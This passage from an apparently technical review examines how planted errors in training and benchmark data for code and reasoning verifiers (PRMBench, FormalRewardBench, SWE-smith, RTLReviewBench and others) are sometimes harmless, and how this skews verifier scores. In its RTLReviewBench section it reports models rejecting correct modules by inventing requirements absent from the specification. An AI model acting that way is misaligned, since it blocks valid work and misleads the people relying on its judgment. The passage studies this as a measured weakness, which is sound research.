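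Weak mutation resembles judging a solution step by step, while strong mutation resembles judging only its answer. The step "3 and −7" is like the input −4 because the intermediate result is wrong but the final one is right. The weak standard is also more practical to apply, because a tool can check for a changed state by running only the original program, as *Using State Infection Conditions to Detect Equivalent Mutants* (2013) explains. Similarly, someone can check whether a step is valid using only the steps before it, without finishing the solution.

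But the comparison fails for steps that are both different and correct. Weak mutation compares the mutant's state with the original's, which corresponds to checking whether a step has the same meaning, not whether it is valid, so it would flag "the numbers differ by 4" like any other change. A program should be in one particular state after each line, at least if the original is the reference, whereas an argument usually has many good next steps. Applying weak mutation to reasoning would therefore mark sound alternatives as errors, while strong mutation would accept any error that happens to cancel out before the final answer.

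The choice also affects how many equivalent mutants a study finds. Foster and colleagues used the weak standard when they judged mutants by hand, partly because showing that a changed state can never reach an output takes a lot of work. Kushigian and colleagues used the strong standard, and nearly a third of the equivalent mutants they found would not have been equivalent under the weak one.

### Redundant steps

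A redundant step is true but unnecessary. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) labels such steps as errors. The benchmark tests whether process reward models can find different types of mistake, and contains 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. For most of the benchmark, GPT-4o rewrote correct mathematical solutions to include a given type of fault. One type is redundancy, although Song and colleagues write that redundant steps "do not affect correctness". They include it because unnecessary steps use computing time and make a solution harder to understand.

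These labels are mistaken if a step only has to be valid to count as correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from Alibaba, one of the strongest process reward models in the comparison, flagged only 5.4% of the steps labelled wrong in the redundancy category, compared with 50.6% in the category for statements that contradict established facts. Song and colleagues see the low scores on redundancy as a weakness of current models. That is true if the user wants concise solutions, but a model used to check whether reasoning is sound should accept a redundant step.

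Chi and Wang also insert redundant steps, which account for 1,185 of their 20,000 training examples. A redundant step repeats a derivation whose conclusion is already in the prefix, so it is valid by their own definition. Their usual check would reject these examples because the step is valid, but they exempt them by classing redundancy as a fault in the structure of the chain. They also label everything after the first error "wrong", so one harmless repetition can cause several sound steps to be used as negative examples.

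Circular reasoning causes a similar confusion because the two sources define it differently. Song and colleagues use the term when a solution returns to a step it has already established before moving on, which is redundant but introduces no false claim. Chi and Wang use it for two steps that rely on each other. Neither step then has independent support, so this is a real gap by the standard of validity. Combining the two datasets under the single label "circular" would teach a verifier to treat both kinds of circularity as equally serious.

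### Python in place of a Lean proof

The opposite problem arises when the work may be right but is not what the task asked for. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, tested whether models could tell correct proofs from incorrect ones in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In 200 of the benchmark's 250 pairs of proofs, the incorrect proof is Lean code that the checker rejects, and in the other 50 it is Python code.

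Ulusan and colleagues give the example of the theorem 2 + 2 = 4, for which the "incorrect" answer is a short Python program that checks whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and prints "Verified!". They acknowledge that the Python may solve the problem correctly, but count it as wrong because the task required a formal proof. The label is right by the standard of compliance but often mistaken by the standard of reachability, because the program can produce the correct answer.

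Whether running Python code can prove a theorem depends on the theorem. Running a calculation is enough to establish that 2 + 2 = 4, but it provides only supporting evidence that n + 0 = n for every whole number n, because a program can try only finitely many values. The label does not distinguish between these two uses of code.

Compliance in turn depends on which instructions apply. To get the Python answers, Ulusan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, for Python code that solved the theorem, and the model complied. Its answers became wrong when the benchmark presented them as responses to a different request.

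The tested models differed in how often they rejected the Python. CompassJudger-14B, a model trained to compare answers, chose the Lean proof in every pair. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best overall score, did so in 72% of pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 38%. The paper's text gives figures of 94% or higher for most of the leading general-purpose models, but its table contradicts this. A pair counted only if the model chose the Lean proof in both answer orders, so a model with a lower figure may have given credit for working code, or its choice may have changed with the order.

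The labels are safer to use for comparing two answers than for judging one answer on its own. A Lean proof that passes the checker is a better answer to a request for a Lean proof than any Python program. If a developer split the pairs into single examples marked "correct" or "incorrect", they would lose the request that justifies the label.

### Mislabeled by which standard?

A training example is therefore mislabeled only relative to a stated standard. How much this can matter is clear from a PRMBench problem that asks for the value of

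(1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8)

The first six steps correctly reduce this to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8), which equals 1/8. The altered solution then tries to calculate the sum of the two sines, which is no use for finding their product. The benchmark labels steps 8 to 15 "wrong":

- Step 8 proposes using the formula for a sum of sines.
- Step 9 gives that formula correctly, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly.
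- Steps 12 and 13 put the sum at √2, or about 1.414, when it is really about 1.307.
- Step 14 is the accurate remark that this does not help with the product.
- Step 15 gives the right answer, 1/8, without showing how to get it.

If every step has to contribute to the solution, only the label on step 15 is mistaken. If a step only has to be true, the five labels on steps 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 are mistaken. If only the final answer matters, all eight labels are. Step 15 does not use the false sum, so the correct answer does not come from errors cancelling out, although Song and colleagues attribute it to "fortunate errors". One of Google's Gemini models accepted the correct formula in step 9, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake.

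One could object that this makes the term "mislabeled" too flexible to be useful. For the same data, the contamination rate, the share of examples labelled wrong that are actually correct, would be one in eight, five in eight or eight in eight, depending on the standard used. A developer could defend almost any dataset by choosing a strict standard after the fact, and a critic could condemn it by choosing a lenient one.

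Before labelling the data, the developer has to choose the standard of correctness that the verifier will apply in use. If the verifier is meant to check whether each step follows, then marking a step wrong because it is unnecessary is a mistake, whatever the labeller intended. Once the standard is fixed, the right label is no longer a matter of preference. No definition of correctness can make the sum of those two sines equal √2. Some labels are also mistaken by every standard considered here, such as one that marks "7 and 3" wrong where the original had "3 and 7".

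Developers can also use a separate label for each judgment about a step. PRMBench's own evaluation procedure uses two scores per step, one for validity and one for redundancy. Training data could do the same, labeling a redundant step as valid but unnecessary, and a Python program as a correct calculation but not a Lean proof. This takes more work, because someone has to judge each property. It also doesn't resolve cases where the task itself is unclear, such as when it doesn't specify which value to keep if merged dictionaries share a key. Neither "correct" nor "wrong" is accurate in such cases, and a developer who cannot clarify the task would do better to leave them out.

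## How often planted errors turn out not to be errors

Researchers can estimate how many planted errors are harmless by checking a sample against the developer's chosen standard of correctness. Published rates range from under 2% to about half. They vary partly because some generators produce far more harmless changes than others, and partly because, as with rule-based mutants, some researchers divide by all mutants and others only by the survivors.

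If a fraction *r* of all mutants are equivalent and a fraction *s* survive, then

equivalent share of survivors = *r* / *s*

### One set of mutants, two rates

Kiele and colleagues report the counts needed to calculate both rates. They took 542 short Python problems from two public collections, HumanEval and MBPP, each with a correct solution and a few tests. They showed a language model the problem, the solution and the tests, and asked for a subtle bug that those tests would miss. Then they ran the resulting code on a much larger set of tests that the model had not seen.

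Their best results came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of its 542 mutants, 28 did not run properly, 6 failed at least one of the tests shown to the model, 443 passed those tests but failed the larger set, and 65 passed every test. One of the researchers read those 65 and judged 9 equivalent, 49 real bugs and 7 ambiguous.

A developer who labelled all 514 executed mutants "wrong" would mislabel 9 of them, or 1.8%, but the same 9 would make up 14% of the data if the developer kept only the 65 survivors. If the ambiguous cases also count as mislabelled, the rates are 3% and 25%. Only 6 of the 9 are strictly equivalent, because the other 3 behave differently on inputs that the task rules out.

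These rates apply to one strong model. With the same prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini produced 464 mutants that ran, and 170 of them (37%) passed every test, compared with 13% for Gemini. Kiele and colleagues classified by hand only the Gemini mutants that passed, so the share of GPT-4.1 Mini's mutants that are equivalent to the original code could be anything up to 37%. There is no reason to assume it is as low as Gemini's.

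In a further experiment, Gemini had up to three attempts per problem. Whenever a mutant passed every test, Gemini received that result and a request for a different mutant. The number of problems whose final mutant still passed every test fell from 65 to 15. No one has classified those 15 mutants. More than 14% of them could be equivalent, even though there are fewer harmless mutants in total.

### Meta's privacy bugs

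Foster and colleagues found much higher rates with ACH, the tool that plants privacy bugs in Meta's apps. In late 2024 they ran it on 10,795 Kotlin classes, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 31,677 mutants. Of these, 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests, and 2,246 of those (25%) were textually identical to the original.

One likely reason is that the prompt described a past privacy fault and asked for a similar one, though many classes have nothing to do with that kind of fault. The search also favoured unchanged code, because ACH stopped working on a class as soon as one mutant compiled and passed the tests, which an unchanged copy always did. If a test caught a bug, ACH could try again.

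Foster and colleagues also examined 381 mutants by hand, from the four platforms with the most mutants, and judged 137 (36%) equivalent. The rate ranged from 30% for WhatsApp to 42% for Messenger. This sample appears to exclude the identical copies. Its breakdown by type of change has no category for unchanged code, and Foster and colleagues add 96 identical copies to the 137 only when they score ACH's equivalence detector.

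The count of harmless mutants therefore has to include both groups. Apart from the identical copies, 6,849 mutants compiled and passed. If 36% of these were equivalent, that is about 2,460, and adding the copies brings the total to about 4,700. By this estimate, 52% of all mutants that compiled and passed, including the copies, were harmless.

Most of the equivalent mutants are easy to remove. In 93 of the 137, the model had only added a comment. (Foster and colleagues put this share at 61% in their text, but their counts give 68%.) A script that deletes comments and then compares the text would find both these mutants and the identical copies. Together, the two groups make up more than four fifths of the estimated total. Of the 288 audited mutants whose code had changed, 44 (15%) were equivalent.

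Even the remaining cases were mostly easy to judge. The assessor had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381 mutants. Foster and colleagues suggest that the model's changes tended to be either obviously harmful or obviously harmless.

The audit may still understate how many single edits were harmless. The prompt asked for a bug in every method of a class, and a new version of the class counted as equivalent only if all its edits were harmless. A version with one real bug and four harmless edits therefore counted as non-equivalent. That label is correct for the class, but it would give a verifier trained to judge single methods four mislabeled negatives. Foster and colleagues' weak standard also lowers the count.

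They compare their 25% with the 10% to 15% typical of rule-based tools, and conclude that language models generate more equivalent mutants. But their 25% is a share of the surviving mutants, while the rule-based range is a share of all mutants. Identical copies make up 7% of all 31,677 mutants, and equivalent mutants of every kind, including those copies, make up about 15%. Excluding mutants that did not compile would raise both figures by an unknown amount. The conclusion is probably right for ACH, since the median rate for rule-based mutants was 3% in the seven Java projects that Kushigian and colleagues studied, but the gap is smaller than 25% or 52% would suggest.

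ACH also tried to generate tests that would kill the 4,660 mutants it had classified as real bugs, and succeeded for about 12% of them. The rest may include many real bugs that are hard to test for, but no test has confirmed that they change the program's behavior.

### Changes that break no test

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, planted bugs in 128 Python repositories to make practice tasks for coding agents. They kept a change only if it made at least one existing test fail, and they report how often this happened:

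| How they made the change | Share that broke a test |
|---|---|
| A language model inserted a bug into a function | 56.0% |
| A program edited the code by rule | 40.2% |
| A language model rewrote a function from its header and description | 35.0% |
| A language model undid an earlier pull request | 33.8% |

When the model was told to insert a bug, 44% of its changes broke no test. Yang and colleagues write that yields may be low because the tests don't cover the changed code or because the change didn't cause a relevant problem. Their figures don't separate the two, so 44% is only an upper limit on the share of changes that left the code's behavior the same.

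The last row of the table suggests that some errors go undetected because the tests don't cover them. Undoing the merged pull requests broke a test only a third of the time. Some of them may only have tidied up the code, so undoing them would do no harm, but others presumably fixed bugs or added features. The hand-checked mutants from the Java library Gson also support this explanation. Among the sampled survivors, 24% of those in code that the tests had run were equivalent, but only 5% of those in code that no test had run. Tests can't catch a mutant they never run, so its survival is hardly evidence that it is harmless.

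Yang and colleagues did not ask for bugs in the rewritten functions, so many of the 65% that broke no test are probably correct. Some of the 35% that broke one may be correct too, because a function can do everything in its description and still fail a test that depends on an unstated detail, such as the wording of an error message. A filter for equivalent mutants would not remove such a function, just as it would not remove a repair. A developer who used it as an example of wrong code would be mislabeling it, judged by its description.

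In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared three systems that plant bugs in Java code, and asked people to judge the mutants that tests had missed. Their own system, BugFarm, finds the statements that contribute least to a code model's internal representation of a function and asks GPT-3.5 to plant bugs there. The other two, LEAM and μBERT, use smaller models trained on code. The three systems together produced 699,575 syntactically correct mutants, of which tests caught 434,215 and missed 265,360.

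Ibrahimzada and colleagues had 97 people judge a sample of 300 of the surviving mutants. (Their introduction gives the sample as 500, but the methods section and the number of labels both fit 300.) The judges ranged from beginners to programmers with at least two years in industry. Three people judged each mutant, and the 900 labels took 290 hours, or about 19 minutes each. Of these labels, 487 were "bug", 384 were "equivalent" and 29 were "unsure". By majority vote, 143 of the 300 mutants (48%) were bugs.

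A majority judged at least 128 of the other 157 mutants equivalent. Each of the 157 had at most one vote for "bug", so any with no "unsure" votes must have had at least two for "equivalent". There were 29 "unsure" votes, so at most 29 of these mutants could have lacked a majority for "equivalent". The equivalent share of the sample was therefore between 43% and 52%.

The vote totals also imply that the judges disagreed about at least 58 of the 300 mutants (19%), and possibly many more. If they had been unanimous about all 143 bugs, those mutants would account for 429 of the 487 votes for "bug". The other 58 votes would have gone to 58 mutants that the majority did not consider bugs. Any split votes on the 143 would mean that the judges disagreed about even more mutants. A majority vote does not make a label reliable in such cases.

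This rate does not apply to all 265,360 survivors, because Ibrahimzada and colleagues sampled equally from each system's mutants even though μBERT had produced more than ten times as many as BugFarm. At most 14% of BugFarm's mutants can be equivalent, compared with 38% of μBERT's and 41% of LEAM's, because tests or judges confirmed the rest as bugs. BugFarm's upper limit is much lower than the 44% for the bugs that Yang and colleagues requested, but Ibrahimzada and colleagues used only methods that the tests covered, which removes one of the two reasons a bug might survive.

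### Checks of altered reasoning

Researchers can't run tests on a step of ordinary reasoning, so they have to ask people to read a sample. Song and colleagues had five volunteers check about 620 items, or 10% of PRMBench. The volunteers judged over 92% of these items to be correctly modified and over 98% to be different from the original.

To pass the first question, an altered solution had to be wrong, contain the intended type of error, and be something a model might plausibly write. About 8% of items failed. Since an item could fail because its mistake was implausible or of another type, that figure is an upper limit on the share of altered solutions that were still correct. The second question checked only for the simplest kind of harmless change, in which the new solution means the same as the old one. Fewer than 2% of items failed it.

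Neither figure applies to single steps, since the volunteers judged each altered solution as a whole. An average item has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are labeled "wrong". An item could pass even if some of its labels were mistaken, as in the problem about the product of four cosines.

The volunteers' check also used the benchmark's own definition of an error, which includes redundancy and circularity. Multiplying the number of items in each category by the average number of error steps per item gives about 13,200 steps labelled "wrong" across the benchmark. Those two categories account for about 3,600 of them (27%). If the steps fit their categories' definitions, more than a quarter of the steps labelled "wrong" are valid, and the volunteers could have approved every one of those labels.

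Song and colleagues also had three people attempt the benchmark's task on 450 items. Their score, the average of their accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, was 83.8 out of 100. They must have made some mistakes, but some of their disagreement with the benchmark's labels may be due to wrong labels, and we can't tell from the score how much.

In *MPBench*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had three annotators, one of them a co-author, check 300 of the 9,745 items in a benchmark of questions with images. The annotators judged whether each error, introduced by GPT-4o, was plausible and of the expected type. Xu and colleagues report an "agreement rate" of over 95%, which could mean that the annotators agreed with each other or that they approved of the items. If they agreed with each other, they could also have agreed that a change was harmless, so the figure sets no limit on the contamination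 rate. Only 100 of the 300 items came from the part of the benchmark that tests whether single steps are correct. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some error-location labels may be inaccurate, particularly in harder mathematics.

One of their filters may even have favoured harmless changes. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro score the steps of each solution, then reviewed the items in which the wrong steps scored far below the correct ones and removed some as too easy. A harmless change is unlikely to score that low, so this filter would normally keep it.

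One example in the instructions for the tested models illustrates a doubtful item. The task is to choose the property that potato chips, a pretzel, fries and ocean water have in common: salty, stretchy or transparent. One possible next step says that the chips, the pretzel and the fries are not transparent. The alternative adds that ocean water can look transparent, so only the water might qualify. Both steps rule out transparency as the common property, but the first has a score of 0.6 and the second has a score of −0.5.

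Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, checked more directly whether the intended error was there. They had GPT-4V write sound explanations of moral judgments about scenes with images, then used fixed rules to remove a premise, introduce a contradiction or add an invented detail. After GPT-5.2 screened the results for the intended error and any others, two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases and found an unintended one in 3.3%. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

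At most 4.2% of the screened explanations therefore lacked their intended error. This figure does not measure how often the edits failed before GPT-5.2 screened them. Errors may also be easier to plant in these explanations than in mathematics, because mentioning an object that isn't in the scene is an error regardless of the rest of the explanation.

In that study's main experiment, Park and colleagues asked 800 people to read one explanation each and say whether it contained an error. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, only 39% of those with an omission, and 15.5% of the sound explanations. They were ordinary readers who did not know whether there was an error to find. Auditors usually know what the edit was supposed to do, which helps them find real errors but may also lead them to accept an edit as an error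 when it is not one.

None of these three checks of reasoning tested only whether an altered step was still correct. Their rates can't be compared directly with the rates for code, where a judge compares two programs.

| Source | Material | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiele and colleagues | Python functions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 514 mutants that ran | 1.8% equivalent |
| Kiele and colleagues | The same functions | 65 mutants that passed every test | 14% equivalent |
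| Foster and colleagues | Kotlin classes, Llama 3.1 70B | 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed | 25% identical to the original |
| Foster and colleagues | The same classes | 381 such mutants, apparently without identical copies | 36% equivalent |
| Yang and colleagues | Python repositories, model told to insert a bug | All candidate changes | 44% broke no test |
| Ibrahimzada and colleagues | Java methods, three generators | 300 mutants that passed every test | 43% to 52% equivalent |
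| Song and colleagues | Mathematical solutions, GPT-4o | About 620 altered solutions | Under 8% failed the check |
| Xu and colleagues | Solutions to questions with images, GPT-4o | 300 items | Over 95% "agreement" |
| Park and colleagues | Explanations of moral judgments | Altered explanations after screening by a model | 4.2% without a confirmed intended error |

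## How false errors distort test scores

Researchers use planted errors to train verifiers, and also to grade verifiers and test suites. If some of those errors are harmless, the grades are wrong. Counting harmless errors, called equivalent mutants in software testing, lowers a test suite's score by a predictable amount. Harmless errors can also distort verifiers' scores enough to rank a worse verifier above a better one.

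### Two versions of the mutation score

The mutation score is the share of killable mutants that a test suite kills. Madeyski and colleagues define it as

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

To calculate it, someone has to find every equivalent mutant by hand, which is slow. In their own experiment, Madeyski and colleagues therefore used a simpler measure, the mutation score indicator, which leaves the equivalents in:

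mutation score indicator = killed mutants / all mutants

Suppose a tool generates 100 mutants, the tests kill 70, and 10 of the 30 survivors are equivalent. The result depends on how the tester handles the survivors and on whether the tool adds duplicates (mutants that behave like one another but not like the original):

| What the tester does | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the 10 equivalents in | 70 / 100 | 70% |
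| Removes the 10 equivalents | 70 / 90 | 77.8% |
| Dismisses all 30 survivors as equivalent | 70 / 70 | 100% |
| Removes the 10 equivalents but adds 50 easily killed duplicates | 120 / 140 | 85.7% |

The mutation score is 77.8%. The indicator is lower because it counts 10 mutants that no test could kill as misses. The score of 100% is too high because it leaves out 20 real bugs that the tests missed. The score of 85.7% is too high because it includes 50 repeat detections of bugs the tests had already caught.

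Leaving equivalent mutants in the count multiplies the score by one minus their share of all mutants. Kushigian and colleagues estimated a median share of about 3% for Java projects, which would lower a score of 77.8% to 75.4%. Two test suites run on the same mutants keep their order, because both scores shrink by the same factor. Comparisons between programs are less reliable. If two suites each killed every killable mutant, one would score 98% on a program with 2% equivalents and the other 95% on a program with 5%.

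A small manual check can show how much equivalent mutants affect a test suite's score. In one comparison in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, two test suites missed the same 165 mutants. A check of 30 of these found 2 (6.7%) that were unkillable. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from 1.8% to 21.3%, but even that range put one suite's corrected score between about 20.5% and 24%.

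Treating every survivor as equivalent is riskier, because the error is largest for the weakest tests. A suite that killed only 10 of the 100 mutants would also score 100%. The shortcut is reasonable if the tests are already very strong. *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants* (Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues, 2016) used it for seven small C programs, each with 512 tests that killed more than 99% of the killable mutants. On average, 809 of a program's 4,850 mutants survived, and at most about 41 of those could have been killable.

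### Credit for the same bug many times

Duplicates are the simplest kind of redundant mutant. More generally, a mutant is redundant if any tests that kill certain other mutants are sure to kill it too. The condition `i < 42` has seven standard replacements. The inputs 41, 42 and 43 cover every case, since `i` can be below 42, equal to it or above it:

| Replacement | Killed by 41 | Killed by 42 | Killed by 43 |
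|---|---|---|---|
| `false` | Yes | No | No |
| `i <= 42` | No | Yes | No |
| `i != 42` | No | No | Yes |
| `i == 42` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `true` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `i > 42` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `i >= 42` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Killing the first three mutants takes all three inputs, which also kill the other four. A tester who tries only 41 and 42 kills six of the seven mutants, a score of 86%, but only two of the three that matter, or 67%. In *Less is more*, Henry, who created the tool PIT, advises against tracking a program's mutation score, partly because PIT users can raise it just by enabling more operators.

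Just and Schweiggert (2014), in *Higher Accuracy and Lower Run Time*, measured this effect in ten Java programs with 410,000 lines of code. They removed redundant mutants of conditions like the one above, which cut the total number of mutants by 27%. The score fell for every test suite. Across all ten programs, it fell from 0.679 to 0.644 for the developers' tests and from 0.547 to 0.485 for tool-generated tests.

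For one program, jaxen, removing the redundant mutants reversed the ranking of the two suites. The generated tests seemed better with all mutants included, at 0.643 against 0.556, but the developers' tests were slightly ahead without the redundant ones, at 0.471 against 0.461. Unlike equivalent mutants, redundant ones can reverse the ranking of two suites that run on the same mutants, because one suite may kill many more of them than the other.

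Some of the drop in these scores may be an error caused by equivalent mutants rather than a correction. Just and Schweiggert divided by all the mutants that the tests had run, including any equivalents. The mutants they kept make narrow changes, such as replacing `<` with `!=`, which are more likely to leave the program's behavior unchanged than the crude changes they removed. The share of equivalents may have risen, so the score would fall further.

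Kurtz and colleagues looked for the smallest set of mutants that represents all the others, and called its members dominator mutants. In their small example, one test kills seven of nine killable mutants, for a score of 0.78, but one of the three dominators, for a score of 0.33. The seven C programs had an average of 41 dominators among 4,850 mutants. Tests designed to kill the mutants from a popular set of operators scored above 0.90 when measured against all killable mutants, but only 0.63 to 0.79 against the dominators.

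In a simulation, Kurtz and colleagues also found that redundant mutants add little work for a tester, because one test kills many of them. Adding 50 redundant mutants for every dominator increased the work by only 20%. Equivalent mutants increased the work in proportion to their number, since someone has to examine each one.

Papadakis and colleagues cite three studies in which non-redundant mutants made up about 9%, 4% and 1.2% of the total. They also cite an estimate that redundant mutants have a more than 60% chance of compromising an arbitrary experiment's conclusions. The dominator score is sensible for judging how thorough the tests are, but not for estimating how many ordinary bugs they would catch, because it gives one hard mutant as much weight as a hundred easy ones.

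### Why verifiers are different

No test can kill an equivalent mutant, but a verifier can reject one by mistake. If the benchmark labels the mutant "wrong", it counts this false rejection as a success.

Let *e* be the contamination rate of the test set. Let *r* be the share of real errors that the verifier detects, and *f* the share of the mislabeled correct examples that it rejects. Then

measured detection = (1 − *e*)*r* + *ef*

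Suppose that 10% of the examples labelled wrong are correct. Verifier A detects 95% of real errors and rejects 5% of correct work. Verifier B detects 92% and rejects 60%, so it is worse in both respects. Their measured detection rates are:

- A: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.860
- B: 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.888

The benchmark ranks B first. A perfect verifier would score 0.9, and one that rejected everything would score 1.

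B scores higher than A when *e* is above about 5.2%, because its extra credit for false rejections, 0.55*e*, then exceeds what it loses on real errors, 0.03(1 − *e*). Several of the contamination rates found for planted errors are above this threshold, especially where developers kept only the mutants that survived their tests. If the two verifiers were closer in detecting real errors, B would overtake A at an even lower rate.

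The ranking is correct again if the benchmark also includes unaltered correct work and gives it equal weight. If each verifier's false rejection rate is the same on this work as on the false errors, A accepts 95% of it and B accepts 40%. Averaging each verifier's accuracy on the two halves gives 0.905 for A and 0.644 for B. The risk of a wrong ranking is therefore greatest when researchers report only how many errors a verifier caught.

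Someone who knows *e* and *f* can recover the true detection rate by subtracting *ef* from the measured rate and dividing by 1 − *e*. For A, this gives (0.86 − 0.005) / 0.9 = 0.95. But *f* is the false rejection rate on harmless edits, which may differ from the rate on ordinary correct work. A condition such as `x.find(y) <= -1` is correct but looks odd, so a verifier may be more likely to reject it.

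### Six hardware modules that were not buggy

In November 2026, the hardware code benchmark *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) provided a real example of this distortion. It tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta on modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each design came with a specification, a correct module that passed a simulated test, and a buggy module that failed it. The models saw the specification and one module at a time, and had to judge the module without running it.

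Mahmud started with 120 pairs, one per design. After running the models, Mahmud inspected the "buggy" modules that had differed from the reference in only a few comparisons and those that contained explicit delays. Six were functionally equivalent to the correct version.

Three of the six had the same logic as the reference but made the simulator wait before updating the output, so the test read an old value. The other three differed only at the start of the simulation. One of these simply copied its input to its output, and all 12 models judged it correct. It failed the test because it missed an event at time zero, which caused 2 mismatches in 100 comparisons.

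Whether these modules are equivalent to the reference depends on what counts as output. Their simulated signals differ from the reference's, but Mahmud attributes the differences to the simulator, not the circuit's logic.

These six modules were 5% of the supposedly buggy ones, but they caused half of the apparent misses. The models accepted a "buggy" module 118 times in 1,440 judgments, and 59 of those were correct verdicts on the six equivalents. Removing the six modules lowered the miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. As models get better at detecting real bugs, a few mislabeled modules account for a larger share of the apparent misses.

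The effect differed between models:

| Model | Bugs missed, 114 clean pairs | "Bugs" missed, all 120 pairs | Correct modules rejected, clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking | 2.6% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 5.8% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 5.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 29.2% | 41.2% |

Claude Haiku with extended thinking and GPT-4.1 mini each missed 3 of the 114 real bugs. Claude accepted all six equivalents and GPT-4.1 mini accepted four. Counting the equivalents as bugs therefore makes GPT-4.1 mini seem better at finding bugs, although it rejects more than half of all correct modules. A difference of two modules is too small to estimate the size of the effect, but it is in the direction that the formula predicts.

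GPT-4.1 rejects correct code even more often, yet it accepted five of the six. These six pairs may have been easier to judge because they were much shorter, averaging about 10 lines compared with 29 for the others. A model's usual false rejection rate is therefore only a rough guide to how it will treat mislabeled examples.

Contamination can also be concentrated in one part of a benchmark. Ten of the 120 buggy modules came from a fine-tuned code generator, and most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs in them. Mahmud traced all of these apparent misses to the three modules with delays. On the other seven, nine of the 12 models missed no bugs. The contamination rate was 5% overall but 30% in this group, which was enough to suggest a weakness that did not exist.

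### What the cleaned benchmark measured

On the 114 clean pairs, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Llama 3.3 70B accounted for 30 of the 59 misses, and the other 11 models each missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. False rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. In these rejections, the models misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements that were not in the specification, or objected to legal constructs. All 12 models failed on one module, but Mahmud attributes this to a mismatch between its specification and its reference, not to a mistake by the models.

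The number of bugs caught is a poor measure on its own, because it can fall even when a model's overall accuracy improves. By default, the models gave a verdict first and a reason afterwards. When Mahmud asked GPT-4.1 to trace the circuit's behavior before giving its verdict, its false rejections fell from 58.8% to 19.3% and its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

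Even when code really is buggy, a model that rejects nearly everything gets credit for bugs it did not identify. Mahmud used two other models to check the reasons given for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, and a third to settle disagreements. The stated reason matched the real defect in 94% of the verdicts. But Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy and correctly explained only 41% of them.

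Requiring a correct explanation would also help with equivalent mutants, since they have no defect to identify. But this works only if the checker is allowed to conclude that the code is correct. Mahmud's judges were told that every module was buggy, which was reasonable after the audit but would have misled them about the six equivalent mutants.

These results have limits. The labels still depend on simulated tests, and Mahmud notes that a formal equivalence check would cover inputs those tests miss. The modules have at most 134 lines, and most come from a public benchmark whose solutions the models may have seen in training.

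### Mutants that are easier than real bugs

Planted errors can distort a score even if every label is right. Of the 114 clean bugs, 97 were natural mistakes by code-writing models and 17 were faults that engineers had inserted by hand. Mahmud also had a set of mutants, made by changing a single operator or value, all of which failed the simulated test. Forty-two designs had both a natural bug and a mutant, so the 12 models made 504 judgments of each kind. They missed the natural bug in 28 judgments (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 (1.8%). Ten of the 12 models missed natural bugs more often than mutants.

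Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, whereas a bug written by a language model is part of code generated to look right. But planted errors are not always easier to spot. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted to train CriticGPT were harder for people to find than natural ones.

Easy mutants raise a verifier's bug-detection score and equivalent mutants usually lower a good verifier's score, so the two effects can cancel out. In this comparison, the models detected 98.2% of the mutants and 94.4% of the natural bugs, and rejected about 21% of the correct modules. If they also rejected 21% of equivalent mutants, a contamination rate of just under 5% would bring the mutant score down to 94.4%, which would match the natural-bug score only by coincidence.

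### Errors that the annotators missed

Work labelled correct can also contain errors that the annotators overlooked. If a verifier finds one, the benchmark counts this as a false rejection. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper counted a solution as correct only if it had received full marks.

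In pessimistic verification, a model checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check reports an error. The version that worked best first checks the whole proof, then each half, then smaller parts, and stops when it finds an error. With this method, GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejection rate rose from 8.3% to 15.0%, although its overall score improved.

Huang and colleagues then read a number of the apparent false alarms from four models and judged whether each objection was sound:

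| Model | Alarms checked | Unfounded objection | Minor error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

In 27 of the 50 apparent false alarms from the GPT-5 and Gemini models, the model had found a critical error, meaning either a mistake that undermined the proof or a gap that was hard to fill. Only 8 of the 50 were unfounded, compared with 18 of 20 for the much smaller Qwen model. Huang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks understate how good strong verifiers are.

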